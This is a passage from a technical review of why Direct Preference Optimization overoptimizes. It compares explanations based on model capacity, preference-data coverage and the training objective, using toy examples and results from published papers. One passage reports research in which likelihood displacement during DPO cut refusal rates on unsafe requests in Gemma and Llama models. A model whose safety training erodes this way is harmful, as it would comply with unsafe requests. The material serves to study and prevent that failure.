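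Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to this design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and graders of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that optimization against each grader could reach. At all three grader sizes, this maximum grew roughly linearly with √(log M). They also proved an upper limit on the gain that depends on M and holds however the grader is built, so in their model no amount of capacity can make up for missing comparisons.

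That model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real graders are useful because they generalize to responses that nobody has compared, and Gao and colleagues think size helps them do this. The proof therefore doesn't rule out their explanation. The fits don't rule it out either, since a larger grader could follow the same growth curve at a higher level.

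### The rewards a policy can express

The argument from expressiveness applies directly to DPO. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent every probability distribution over responses, which real networks cannot do. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) starts from this mismatch.

A reward can be represented as a long list of numbers, one for each combination of prompt and response. Each setting of the policy's parameters produces one such list, its implicit reward. As the parameters vary, these lists form a surface with at most as many dimensions as the policy has parameters. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are so many more possible responses that the surface has far fewer dimensions than the space of all rewards. The true reward may lie on the surface, close to it or far from it.

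If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it, given enough data. Otherwise DPO has to settle for some other point. Gopalan and colleagues show that with unlimited data it picks the implicit reward that minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL( p\*(y, y′) ‖ p(y, y′) )

The sum runs over pairs of responses, and n(y, y′) is the number of times the pair is compared in the dataset. p\* is the true probability of preferring y to y′, and p is the probability computed from the implicit reward with the Bradley-Terry formula. The result follows because DPO's average loss on a pair is this divergence plus a term that does not depend on the policy.

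Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the surface, using a distance that depends on how often each pair is compared. When no policy fits all the pairs at once, DPO fits the frequently compared pairs well and the others less well.

### Three responses and one parameter

The harm this can do shows up in an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Response 2 is the best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and the policy has a single parameter θ:

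π is proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1)

Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely. Response 3 always stays between them, so this policy can't express that 1 and 2 are both better than 3. With the penalty coefficient β at 1, the three comparisons call for different values of θ:

| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap in implicit reward | θ that fits this pair exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
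| 1 against 2 | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| 2 against 3 | 2 | −θ | −2 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | θ | 1 |

The comparisons that involve response 2 push θ toward negative values, which favor the best response. Comparisons of 1 with 3 push θ toward positive values, because this policy can only put 1 above 3 by putting 2 below it. The sign of θ therefore depends on how many comparisons of each kind there are.

With 10 comparisons of each kind, DPO gives θ = −0.43 and the policy is (0.21, 0.48, 0.31). Its average true reward is 2.17, up from 2 for the reference model. With 50 comparisons of 1 with 3 and 5 of each other kind, DPO gives θ = 0.40 and the policy is (0.47, 0.21, 0.32). The best response is now the least likely, and the average true reward is 1.90, lower than the reference model's.

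The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities, so neither more data in the same proportions nor a better optimizer would change the result. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, DPO lowers the probability of the best response whenever comparisons of responses 1 and 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as either. IPO fails in the same way with these counts, although its policy moves less.

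Adding a second parameter, φ, that raises responses 1 and 2 together removes the problem. The policy is then proportional to (e^(θ+φ), e^(−θ+φ), 1), and setting θ = −0.5 and φ = 1.5 reproduces all three true gaps. This gives a policy of (0.24, 0.67, 0.09) and an average reward of 2.58. Because the policy now fits every pair exactly, the comparison counts no longer matter, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses.

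This strongly supports a limit on absolute capacity. The grader and the policy are the same size throughout, the labels follow the true reward, and adding capacity fixes the failure. But balancing the comparisons also fixes it, even with the single parameter. Gopalan and colleagues attribute the failure to limited capacity interacting with the frequencies of the pairs. Missing responses do not cause it, because the reference model gives all three responses the same probability.

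The example also does not show the rise and then fall in quality seen in real runs. The average true reward is below 2 for every positive θ, so with the lopsided counts quality falls from the first update. A large model might improve first on prompts where it can express the preferences and only later get worse on the others, which would explain the pattern, but Gopalan and colleagues do not test for that.

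### AuxDPO

One could enlarge the policy until it can express the true reward, but Gopalan and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy. Their method, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra number δ, which counts as part of its reward during training. With m as the gap between the two implicit rewards, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( m + δ_w − δ_l )

where δ_w belongs to the preferred response and δ_l to the other. The extra numbers play no part in the finished policy.

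If δ were free to take any value, it could explain all the preferences by itself and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore adds a penalty that confines δ to rewards that would not change the result of two-stage training, at least for small movements away from the reference model. The penalty multiplies each δ by the gradient of the reference model's log-probability for that response and pushes the average of these products toward zero.

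In the three-response example, the condition allows an equal bonus for responses 1 and 2. AuxDPO learns a bonus of 1.5 and θ = −0.5, which together reproduce the true gaps regardless of the counts. The bonus accounts for responses 1 and 2 both being better than 3, so θ only has to account for 2 being better than 1. The resulting policy is (0.19, 0.51, 0.30), and its average true reward is 2.20.

Two-stage training with the correct reward would do even better. When β is 1, the best θ is close to −1 and gives an average reward of 2.42. AuxDPO does not reach this reward because it relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy changes little, but overoptimization is worst when β is small.

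Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models, training all their parameters. They used two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, which pairs good responses with bad ones. In the in-domain tests they trained on part of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the transfer tests they trained on UltraFeedback, a large general preference dataset. A model counted as correct when it gave the better response a higher score than the worse one. They report each method's percentage change in accuracy from the starting model, and the table shows how many points higher AuxDPO's figure is than DPO's.

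| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, transfer | RewardBench 2, in-domain | RewardBench 2, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 8.7 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.3 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.7 | 18.1 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison. If it works by making up for limited capacity, its lead should shrink as models grow. On average it does, from 14 points to 13 to 10. But that is a small drop for a 13-fold increase in size, and the models come from two families.

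Accuracy on given pairs also poorly predicts the quality of what a DPO policy writes, so the results for generated answers matter more. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After in-domain training, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

Another experiment varied capacity within a single model by freezing part of the network. Accuracy generally improved as the team trained a larger share of the parameters, with little gain beyond 75%. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only the last layer, or a small add-on to it, was trainable. This is what the capacity view predicts. The comparison is cleaner than one between different models because the starting model and the data stay the same.

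The gains still don't prove that limited capacity was DPO's problem in the full-sized runs. AuxDPO adds a free parameter for every response, which could also help by absorbing mistaken labels or keeping the policy from fitting individual pairs too closely. The team also didn't track quality against KL divergence, so it's unclear whether AuxDPO removes the hump or shifts it to a different KL value.

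### When a separate reward model helps

Two-stage training would not have failed in the three-response example if its reward model could represent the true rewards. It would have learned them first and then looked for the best policy that the single parameter allows. But a separate reward model may also be unable to represent the true rewards. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out which method performs better in each case. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

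| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | The two methods tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy is too narrow | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can win |

Their example for a narrow policy uses essentially the same one-parameter family, but now responses 1 and 2 both have a true reward of 1, and response 3 has a reward of 0. A good policy should drop response 3, and moving θ far in either direction would do that. However, DPO leaves θ at zero for every β, because raising θ improves the fit for 1 against 3 but worsens it equally for 2 against 3, and it also wrongly separates 1 from 2.

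Two-stage training has access to the rewards and doesn't need to reproduce the gaps between them. With β at 0.1, always giving response 1 scores 0.89 on the penalized objective, while staying at the reference model scores 0.67. Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO, which collects comparisons on fresh samples from the current policy, does not always close such a performance gap.

In the example for a narrow reward model, the policy is unrestricted and the reward model is restricted instead. It has to score response 3 midway between the other two. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy where it started, while DPO reaches the optimum.

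When the policy and the reward model are both too narrow, DPO and two-stage training end at the same policy if the reward model can represent the same set of rewards as the policy's log-ratios. Online DPO can beat both in that case. If the reward model can represent all of those rewards and more, two-stage training does better than DPO in some cases and worse in others, so a more expressive reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, even in theory.

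Shi and colleagues tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a dataset about safe answers. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and its output. They compared two-stage training with online DPO, repeating each experiment with three random seeds. Two-stage training performed better with a restricted policy and a perfect reward model, while online DPO performed better with an unrestricted policy and a restricted reward model. Online DPO also performed better when both were restricted, which the team attributes to the weakness of that particular reward model.

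### Why the policy has the harder job

A policy has a harder task than a reward model of the same size. The reward model scores a finished response, but the policy generates one token at a time. To express the same reward, it has to estimate at every step how good the finished response is likely to be after each possible next token.

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it ends with the correct number. The reward model only has to check the ending. The optimal policy has to favor opening words that tend to lead to the correct number. Which openings do so depends on how the reference model would continue them. The policy's target therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

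*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme version of this. For some ordinary language models and some simple programs that accept or reject responses, no model that writes token by token can reproduce the original model's distribution restricted to accepted responses.

Shi and colleagues think this explains why small reward models often work well enough. OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT, an early assistant with 175 billion. On this account, DPO may waste capacity by requiring the grader to be a policy. A separate reward model of the same size might represent a reward that the policy's log-ratio cannot.

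The harder target also takes more data to learn, even when the policy can represent it. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task in which a response has two tokens and the reward of the first token depends on only k of its d features. A reward model can use this sparsity, so its squared error in estimating reward gaps shrinks like k log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. The policy's target also includes how promising each first token is, which can depend on all d features. No fitting method can make the policy's error shrink faster than d/n.

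The advantage is larger when fewer features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which a good reward model needed 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, and ignoring constants, the reward model's error would then be about 2 to 3.5 times smaller.

The proof also assumes a fitting method that limits the number of features used, which is slow when there are many features to choose from. For a faster method that penalizes large weights, the guaranteed error shrinks only as 1/√n. At the sample sizes where the lower limit on DPO's error applies (n of order d² or more), that guarantee is no better than DPO's. Most reward models use neither method, so experiments are needed to determine their advantage in practice.

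In a small experiment, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, once as a reward model and once with DPO. When data were scarce, the explicit reward model learned the preferences better than the implicit one did. Since the two networks were almost the same size, parameter count can't account for the difference.

### What these arguments predict for DPO

Overoptimization with a grader as large as the policy is evidence against the view that the limit is the grader's capacity relative to the policy's. The limit may still be the grader's absolute capacity. If it is, larger DPO models should overoptimize less, as they do in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

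If the grader's limited expressiveness is the problem, a DPO policy can get worse even with unlimited clean data, and which responses are affected depends on which pairs the dataset compares most often. Training more of the network's parameters should then help, and so should using a separate grader that can represent rewards the policy can't.

Results from DPO alone cannot show that grader capacity is responsible for the improvement with size, because the policy grows along with the grader. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, enlarging the policy alone left overoptimization almost unchanged. If the same were true of DPO, the milder decline would come from the grader. But their graders stayed fixed during optimization, while DPO's changes with every update. Separating the two effects requires enlarging the grader while keeping the policy the same size, which DPO's implicit reward does not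 allow.

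## The view that the preference data are the limit

Each comparison in the TL;DR dataset covers only two summaries of a post, but a policy could write a vast number of others that no comparison includes. On this view, quality falls once the policy moves toward responses that nobody ranked. A larger reward model would have the same problem, because the data would still lack judgments of those responses.

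### Many policies fit the same comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues make the argument precise with linear algebra. They write the policy as a vector with one entry, log(π / π_ref), for each combination of prompt and response. They write each comparison as a vector of the same length, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the other and 0 everywhere else. The dot product of the two vectors is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, and β times that difference is the gap m in DPO's loss.

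The comparison vectors form the rows of a matrix Q. The null space of Q consists of the changes to the policy's vector that leave all the products the same, so these changes don't affect the loss. The null space is huge because Q has far more columns than rows.

The proposition requires that the null space contain a change that affects only responses in the dataset, and that every prompt have at least one response outside the dataset. Infinitely many policies then minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the dataset. To construct one, we start from any minimizer and apply a change that lowers the probability of responses in the dataset but keeps every gap the same. The probabilities now add up to less than one, so we give the remainder to a response outside the dataset. No comparison involves that response, so the loss stays the same.

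The smallest example has one prompt, three responses and two conflicting comparisons: one judge preferred response 1 to response 2, and another preferred 2 to 1. If the reference model gives these two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets this condition. So does (0, 0, 1), which always gives the response that nobody judged. (Strictly, the second policy is a limit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) fits exactly as well as the first.)

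The first condition always holds, because lowering the log-ratios of all of a prompt's compared responses by the same amount leaves every gap unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues consider this condition the harder one to satisfy and use the conflicting comparisons to satisfy it, but the conflict matters because it gives DPO's loss a minimum. If the judges all agreed, a wider gap would always lower the loss.

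More comparisons of the same responses don't determine the probability of a response that judges never see. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If judges compare A with B a million times but never see C, the best fit with β at 1 makes B 1.63 times as likely as A. The fit is equally good whether C's probability is 0, 0.99 or the correct 0.53.

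Extra capacity doesn't remove any of these solutions, since a more expressive network can represent more policies. But the argument depends on the assumption that training can set each log-ratio independently. In a real network, all responses share parameters, so training on one comparison also changes the probabilities of many other responses. Whether those changes are good has to be tested experimentally.

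### A toy language with 27 responses

Rafailov and colleagues tested a small recurrent network that picks one of three actions at each of three steps, much as a language model picks tokens, so there are 27 possible sequences. They first trained the network to imitate three of the sequences. Then they trained it on a single comparison between two of those three, using DPO, IPO or SLiC at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

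Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the comparison, mostly to a few of them. The sequences in the comparison could lose much of their probability. With DPO, the preferred sequence kept a large share in some runs, and repeated runs distributed the rest differently, as one would expect if many policies fit the comparison equally well.

The experiment shows that sharing parameters doesn't by itself keep probability on the compared responses. But the 27 sequences have no true reward, so the experiment can't show whether quality fell. The team also didn't vary the network's size.

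### Why preferred responses become less likely

In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes how the probabilities of both responses in a pair tend toward zero, and looks for versions of DPO that prevent this. The loss permits it because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. If the preferred response falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the other from 0.10 to 0.01, the preferred response becomes five times as likely as the other and the loss decreases, while 0.14 of the probability goes to other responses. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about the accuracy of the implicit reward, which measures only whether the ratio between the two probabilities moved in favor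 of the preferred response.

Moving away from the reference model normally causes some decline. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, win rate improved early in the decline.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the phenomenon likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the responses that gain the lost probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest experiment, each prompt was a question about whether the model agrees with a statement. After fine-tuning a model to answer with a chosen token, they trained it with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

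| Model | Pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No with a leading space, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and Yeah |

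When the two answers had similar meanings, much of the probability often went to the opposite answer. This also happened with IPO and when the initial fine-tuning was skipped.

The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, and each token also has a vector. A token's probability rises with the inner product of its vector and h. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", gradient descent moves h in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Any other token whose vector points in that direction also becomes more likely.

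Suppose these vectors have only one component that matters here, with a value of 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. No minus Never is then +1, which points toward Yes. Suppose also that the starting probabilities are 0.05 for Yes, 0.90 for No and 0.05 for Never. After h moves 2 units in that direction, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.002. No was 18 times as likely as Never and is now 133 times as likely, so the loss is much lower, but the model now usually answers Yes.

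Vectors in real models have thousands of components, and a network with 8 billion parameters can learn to answer one prompt with "Sure". Earlier researchers had suggested limited capacity as a cause of displacement, but this experiment shows that displacement can happen even when the model has enough capacity. The comparison ranks "Sure" above "Yes" but includes no information about "No", so the geometry of the vectors determines what happens to "No".

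### Which pairs do the damage

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let a be the sum of the network's vectors h over all positions in the preferred response, and b the same sum for the other response. The score is

a · b − a · a

The score is high when b points in the same direction as a and is at least as long. The team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took five groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and trained models on each. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose in the groups with low scores and fell in those with high scores, and it fell further the higher the scores were. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the falls.

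They then showed that displacement can weaken safety training. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two replies to each request, and labeled refusals as better. In more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, so DPO often had to separate two good answers. Although the labels favored only refusals, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

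Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusals more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. The same networks did better with less data, which supports the data view. But in this case the dataset needed pairs with clearer contrasts, and collecting more pairs like the original ones would not have helped.

Probability can also move away from both compared responses and concentrate on outputs that were already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes this as squeezing.

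### When the probability goes to something better

Training should sometimes move probability to unseen responses. If both responses in a pair are mediocre, a good policy should produce something else. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* when DPO can find a better response.

The paper's example has three responses, each described by two features: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the features. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the third response is best. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the first response the best and contradict its conclusion.) Judges compare only the first two responses. For a policy restricted to weighted sums of these features, the gap of 4.5 between those two implies that the third is another 4.5 better. With β at 10 and a uniform reference model,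 DPO ends at probabilities of (0.20, 0.31, 0.49), having moved probability from both compared responses to the best one, which no judge saw.

The inference is correct only because the true reward follows the features. If the third response were terrible for a reason the features don't capture, the same comparisons would still give it 0.49.

Song and colleagues ran a larger version with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Under both DPO and reinforcement learning, the probability of the preferred responses fell, while the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, rose. They then removed the features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, and used 500 responses with random rewards. DPO still raised the average probability of the half of the responses that were not in the data, regardless of their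 rewards.

The null-space argument is thus strongest for a policy that cannot generalize. Song and colleagues' successful policy is restricted, and the restriction lets two responses determine the reward of a third. A shortage of data is therefore hard to separate from a poor choice of network, because the comparisons needed depend on how the network generalizes from each one.

### What offline training needs from the data

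Reinforcement learning can also go wrong outside the preference data, because an explicit reward model extrapolates there. The advantage of reinforcement learning over offline DPO is that it applies a penalty to the responses the policy generates.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, illustrate this with three responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss is as low as it can be whenever the second response has zero probability, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) is an optimal policy. PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm) would end at (1, 0, 0), because any weight on the third response makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach this way also minimizes DPO's loss, but that PPO cannot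 reach every policy that minimizes DPO's loss.

In this example the fitted reward gap is infinite because the second response never wins. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains when rewards are finite and the implicit reward is almost right. They distinguish two kinds of coverage. Global coverage requires that, for some constant C, no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

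DPO needs global coverage, and the proof uses an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the third response zero probability, and the implicit reward is 0.1 too low on each of the other two. With β at 1, each of those two keeps e^−0.1, or about 90%, of its correct probability. The other 10% has to go to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. The harm in this proof comes from how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and the third response need not be bad.

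Local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning if the learned rewards are bounded, say between −R and R. Moving away from the reference model can then raise the average reward by at most 2R. Any policy that does at least as well as the reference model on the penalized objective therefore has a KL divergence from it of at most 2R/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that bound.

The gap between the methods is less clear-cut for real language models, which never give a response exactly zero probability. Global coverage then holds, but the bound on DPO's error grows in proportion to C, which is too large for the bound to be useful. For a 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.1, C is at least 10^100. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can be exponentially large too. They also assume a limit on explicit rewards but none on DPO's log-ratios.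 They justify this by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize explicit rewards, but without that limit, reinforcement learning would also fail in their counterexample.

### Better data and tighter control

Xu and colleagues also changed the data while keeping a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and measured the share of responses that an evaluation model judged safe. Each DPO row after the first adds one change to the row above it.

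| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| First fine-tune on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Drop pairs in which both responses are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The fine-tuning brought the reference model closer to the responses in the dataset, and safety rose by 16 points. Dropping pairs raised safety by another 24 points, but the last step removed most of the information about helpfulness, and the helpfulness score collapsed. None of these gains required a larger network. Training on fresh samples from the policy also helped, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that, with large enough batches, each update of this kind improves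 coverage for the next one.

Song and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no additional judgments. Their method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), trains on the original pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty computed on responses that the policy has just written. Nobody labels those responses. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, it gave these results:

| Policy size | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
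|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 45 | 27 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69 | 49 |

The improvement came without new preference data or a larger grader. Gaps in the data evidently do less harm when the policy stays closer to the reference model, so the data limit how far a policy can safely move.

Some evidence counts against the data view. Online methods usually outperform offline ones, and a natural explanation is that they train on more diverse responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) examines this hypothesis and several others, and according to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explains the gap.

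### Giving less weight to pairs the policy has left behind

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to offline data, which weaken DPO's built-in penalty. Near the start of training, DPO's loss is approximately the sum of a term that widens the implicit reward gap between preferred and rejected responses and a term that penalizes the square of that gap. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term matches that of the KL penalty. Offline, the pairs come from the reference model, and the gradients stop matching as the policy moves away from that model. The squared term then restrains the policy only on responses typical of the reference model, and it can push probability toward responses outside the data.

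Their remedy, importance sampling, is a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

w = [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] · [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

If the policy is a tenth as likely as the reference model to write each response in a pair, the pair gets a weight of 0.01. If it is twice as likely to write each one, the weight is 4. As long as the policy and the reference model can produce the same responses, the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on pairs drawn from the current policy. Because the ratios multiply over many tokens, a few weights can become very large, so the method caps them. The cap makes training more stable but adds some bias.

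The team tested it on the 3-billion-parameter Llama policies described earlier. At β = 0.01, where plain DPO peaked early and declined, the weighted version kept improving or stayed level over two epochs. It settled at a KL divergence of about 30. (A rival method with a stronger penalty, χ-PO, also avoided the decline.) On the other tests the gains over DPO were modest:

| Test | DPO | With importance sampling |
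|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless, win rate judged by a reward model | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Helpful and Harmless, win rate judged by GPT-4 | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 5.39 | 5.44 |

The weights can't add information about responses that nobody compared. They shrink as the policy moves away from the data, so the updates get smaller and training in effect stops early. Continued training on pairs that the policy would no longer generate seems to have caused the decline, and reducing the influence of those pairs stopped the decline without any increase in capacity.

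### How much gain a dataset can support

If data limit how far a policy should move, one would like to know the distance. Aouad and colleagues, whose experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model appeared in the previous section, derive an answer from a simple model. Each possible response has an independent reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. A policy that has learned from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from the reference model can then improve its average reward by at most

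σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Both limits arise because it is hard to find a very good response among random ones. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can identify an outstanding response only among those. A KL budget of K allows roughly the same selection as choosing the best of e^K samples. The team also constructs datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, even when the labels are noisy.

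Adding data therefore raises the limit only slowly. If p is 1, the limit is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

To test the dependence on M, the team increased M by adding prompts. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs of responses for each. The team evaluated each grader on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using either best-of-N or a reweighting of the samples that approximates the optimal KL-penalized policy.

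A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when labels were noiseless, and about 95% to 96% in the noisy settings with the two smaller graders. With the smallest grader, noiseless labels and best-of-N, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0% in the same setting, and with noisy labels it fit the smallest grader's results slightly better than √(log M) did. The data clearly show strongly diminishing returns as M grows but only weakly favor the square root over log M alone.

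The formula implies that the budget K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused. A larger one can't raise the attainable gain, and with an imperfect grader it risks overoptimization. Doubling the dataset justifies adding only about 0.7 to K. For TL;DR's 92,000 pairs, log M is about 11, well below the divergences of 45 and 69 that Song and colleagues measured for DPO. This comparison is only suggestive, because the theory gives a growth rate rather than an exact setting, and a language model's KL divergence can come partly from changes of wording that don't affect quality.

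These results apply to DPO only by inference. The upper limit covers every way of learning from the comparisons, including DPO, but only in a model where rewards are independent. The experiments used explicit reward models to select or reweight samples from a fixed policy rather than to train one, and the preferences came from a gold model instead of people.

### The reply from the capacity side

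A shortage of comparisons can't explain every failure, since a policy too limited to express the true reward can get worse under DPO even with unlimited data. It also doesn't easily explain the effect of model size. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies of three sizes on the same TL;DR pairs, and the largest declined less than the smallest. If the number of comparisons were the only limit, all three should have declined by similar amounts.

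A defender of the data view can answer that larger models infer more from each comparison, so the same dataset effectively covers more responses for them. This is plausible, but if so, capacity matters too, because the amount of data a policy needs depends on the network being trained. Separating the effects of data and capacity would require varying the number of comparisons and the size of the network independently, and tracking quality against KL divergence in each DPO run. Gao and colleagues varied both for explicit reward models, but the DPO experiments described so far either varied size with the dataset fixed or changed the data without a matching range of sizes.

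## The view that the training objective is the limit

How much training on a given dataset changes a network depends on the loss. DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but several groups argue that the final loss enforces this penalty weakly or not at all. If they are right, a better loss should prevent the decline without changing the network or the comparisons.

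### A unanimous pair

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, illustrate the problem with a case in which the reference model gives two responses equal probability and every judge prefers the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward gap, so DPO's loss has no minimum. Since the gap m between the implicit rewards is β times the difference in log-ratios, training can always lower the loss by making the second response less likely.

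*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that the penalty coefficient β can slow the policy's approach to its limit but can't change that limit. A loss of 0.01 requires m to reach 4.6. If β is 10, the first response then has to be 1.6 times as likely as the second. If β is 1, it has to be about 100 times as likely, and if β is 0.1, about 10^20 times. In every case, a wider gap would lower the loss further, so the policy tends toward one that never gives the second response.

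Preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair. If 80% of people prefer the first response, the true reward gap is about 1.4, but a single judgment makes the preference look like 100% one way or the other.

An explicit reward model has the same problem in theory, because the reward gap that best fits a unanimous pair is also infinite. In practice, developers regularize reward models, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective during reinforcement learning. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this underfitting makes the two-stage pipeline more robust. DPO skips the reward-modeling stage, where the underfitting happens, although a team can still stop training early.

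### IPO's finite target

To find a better loss, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write a more general objective. The policy is trained to maximize the average of some function Ψ(q), minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the model that produced the data. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO and the two-stage pipeline both correspond to Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), which has no upper limit. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% increases this function about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

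IPO uses Ψ(q) = q instead, which can't exceed 1, so a strong enough penalty can always outweigh it. The resulting loss is (m − 1)², which is lowest when the difference in log-ratios is 1/β. (The paper uses a coefficient τ equal to half this β.) In the example with two responses, IPO gives the preferred one a probability of 52% when β is 10, 73% when β is 1 and 99.995% when β is 0.1. Under DPO, this probability tends toward 100% in all three cases.

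The team also trained small policies on three responses, with one comparison for each pair and a consistent ranking. DPO ended up always giving the top-ranked response, however strong the penalty. IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

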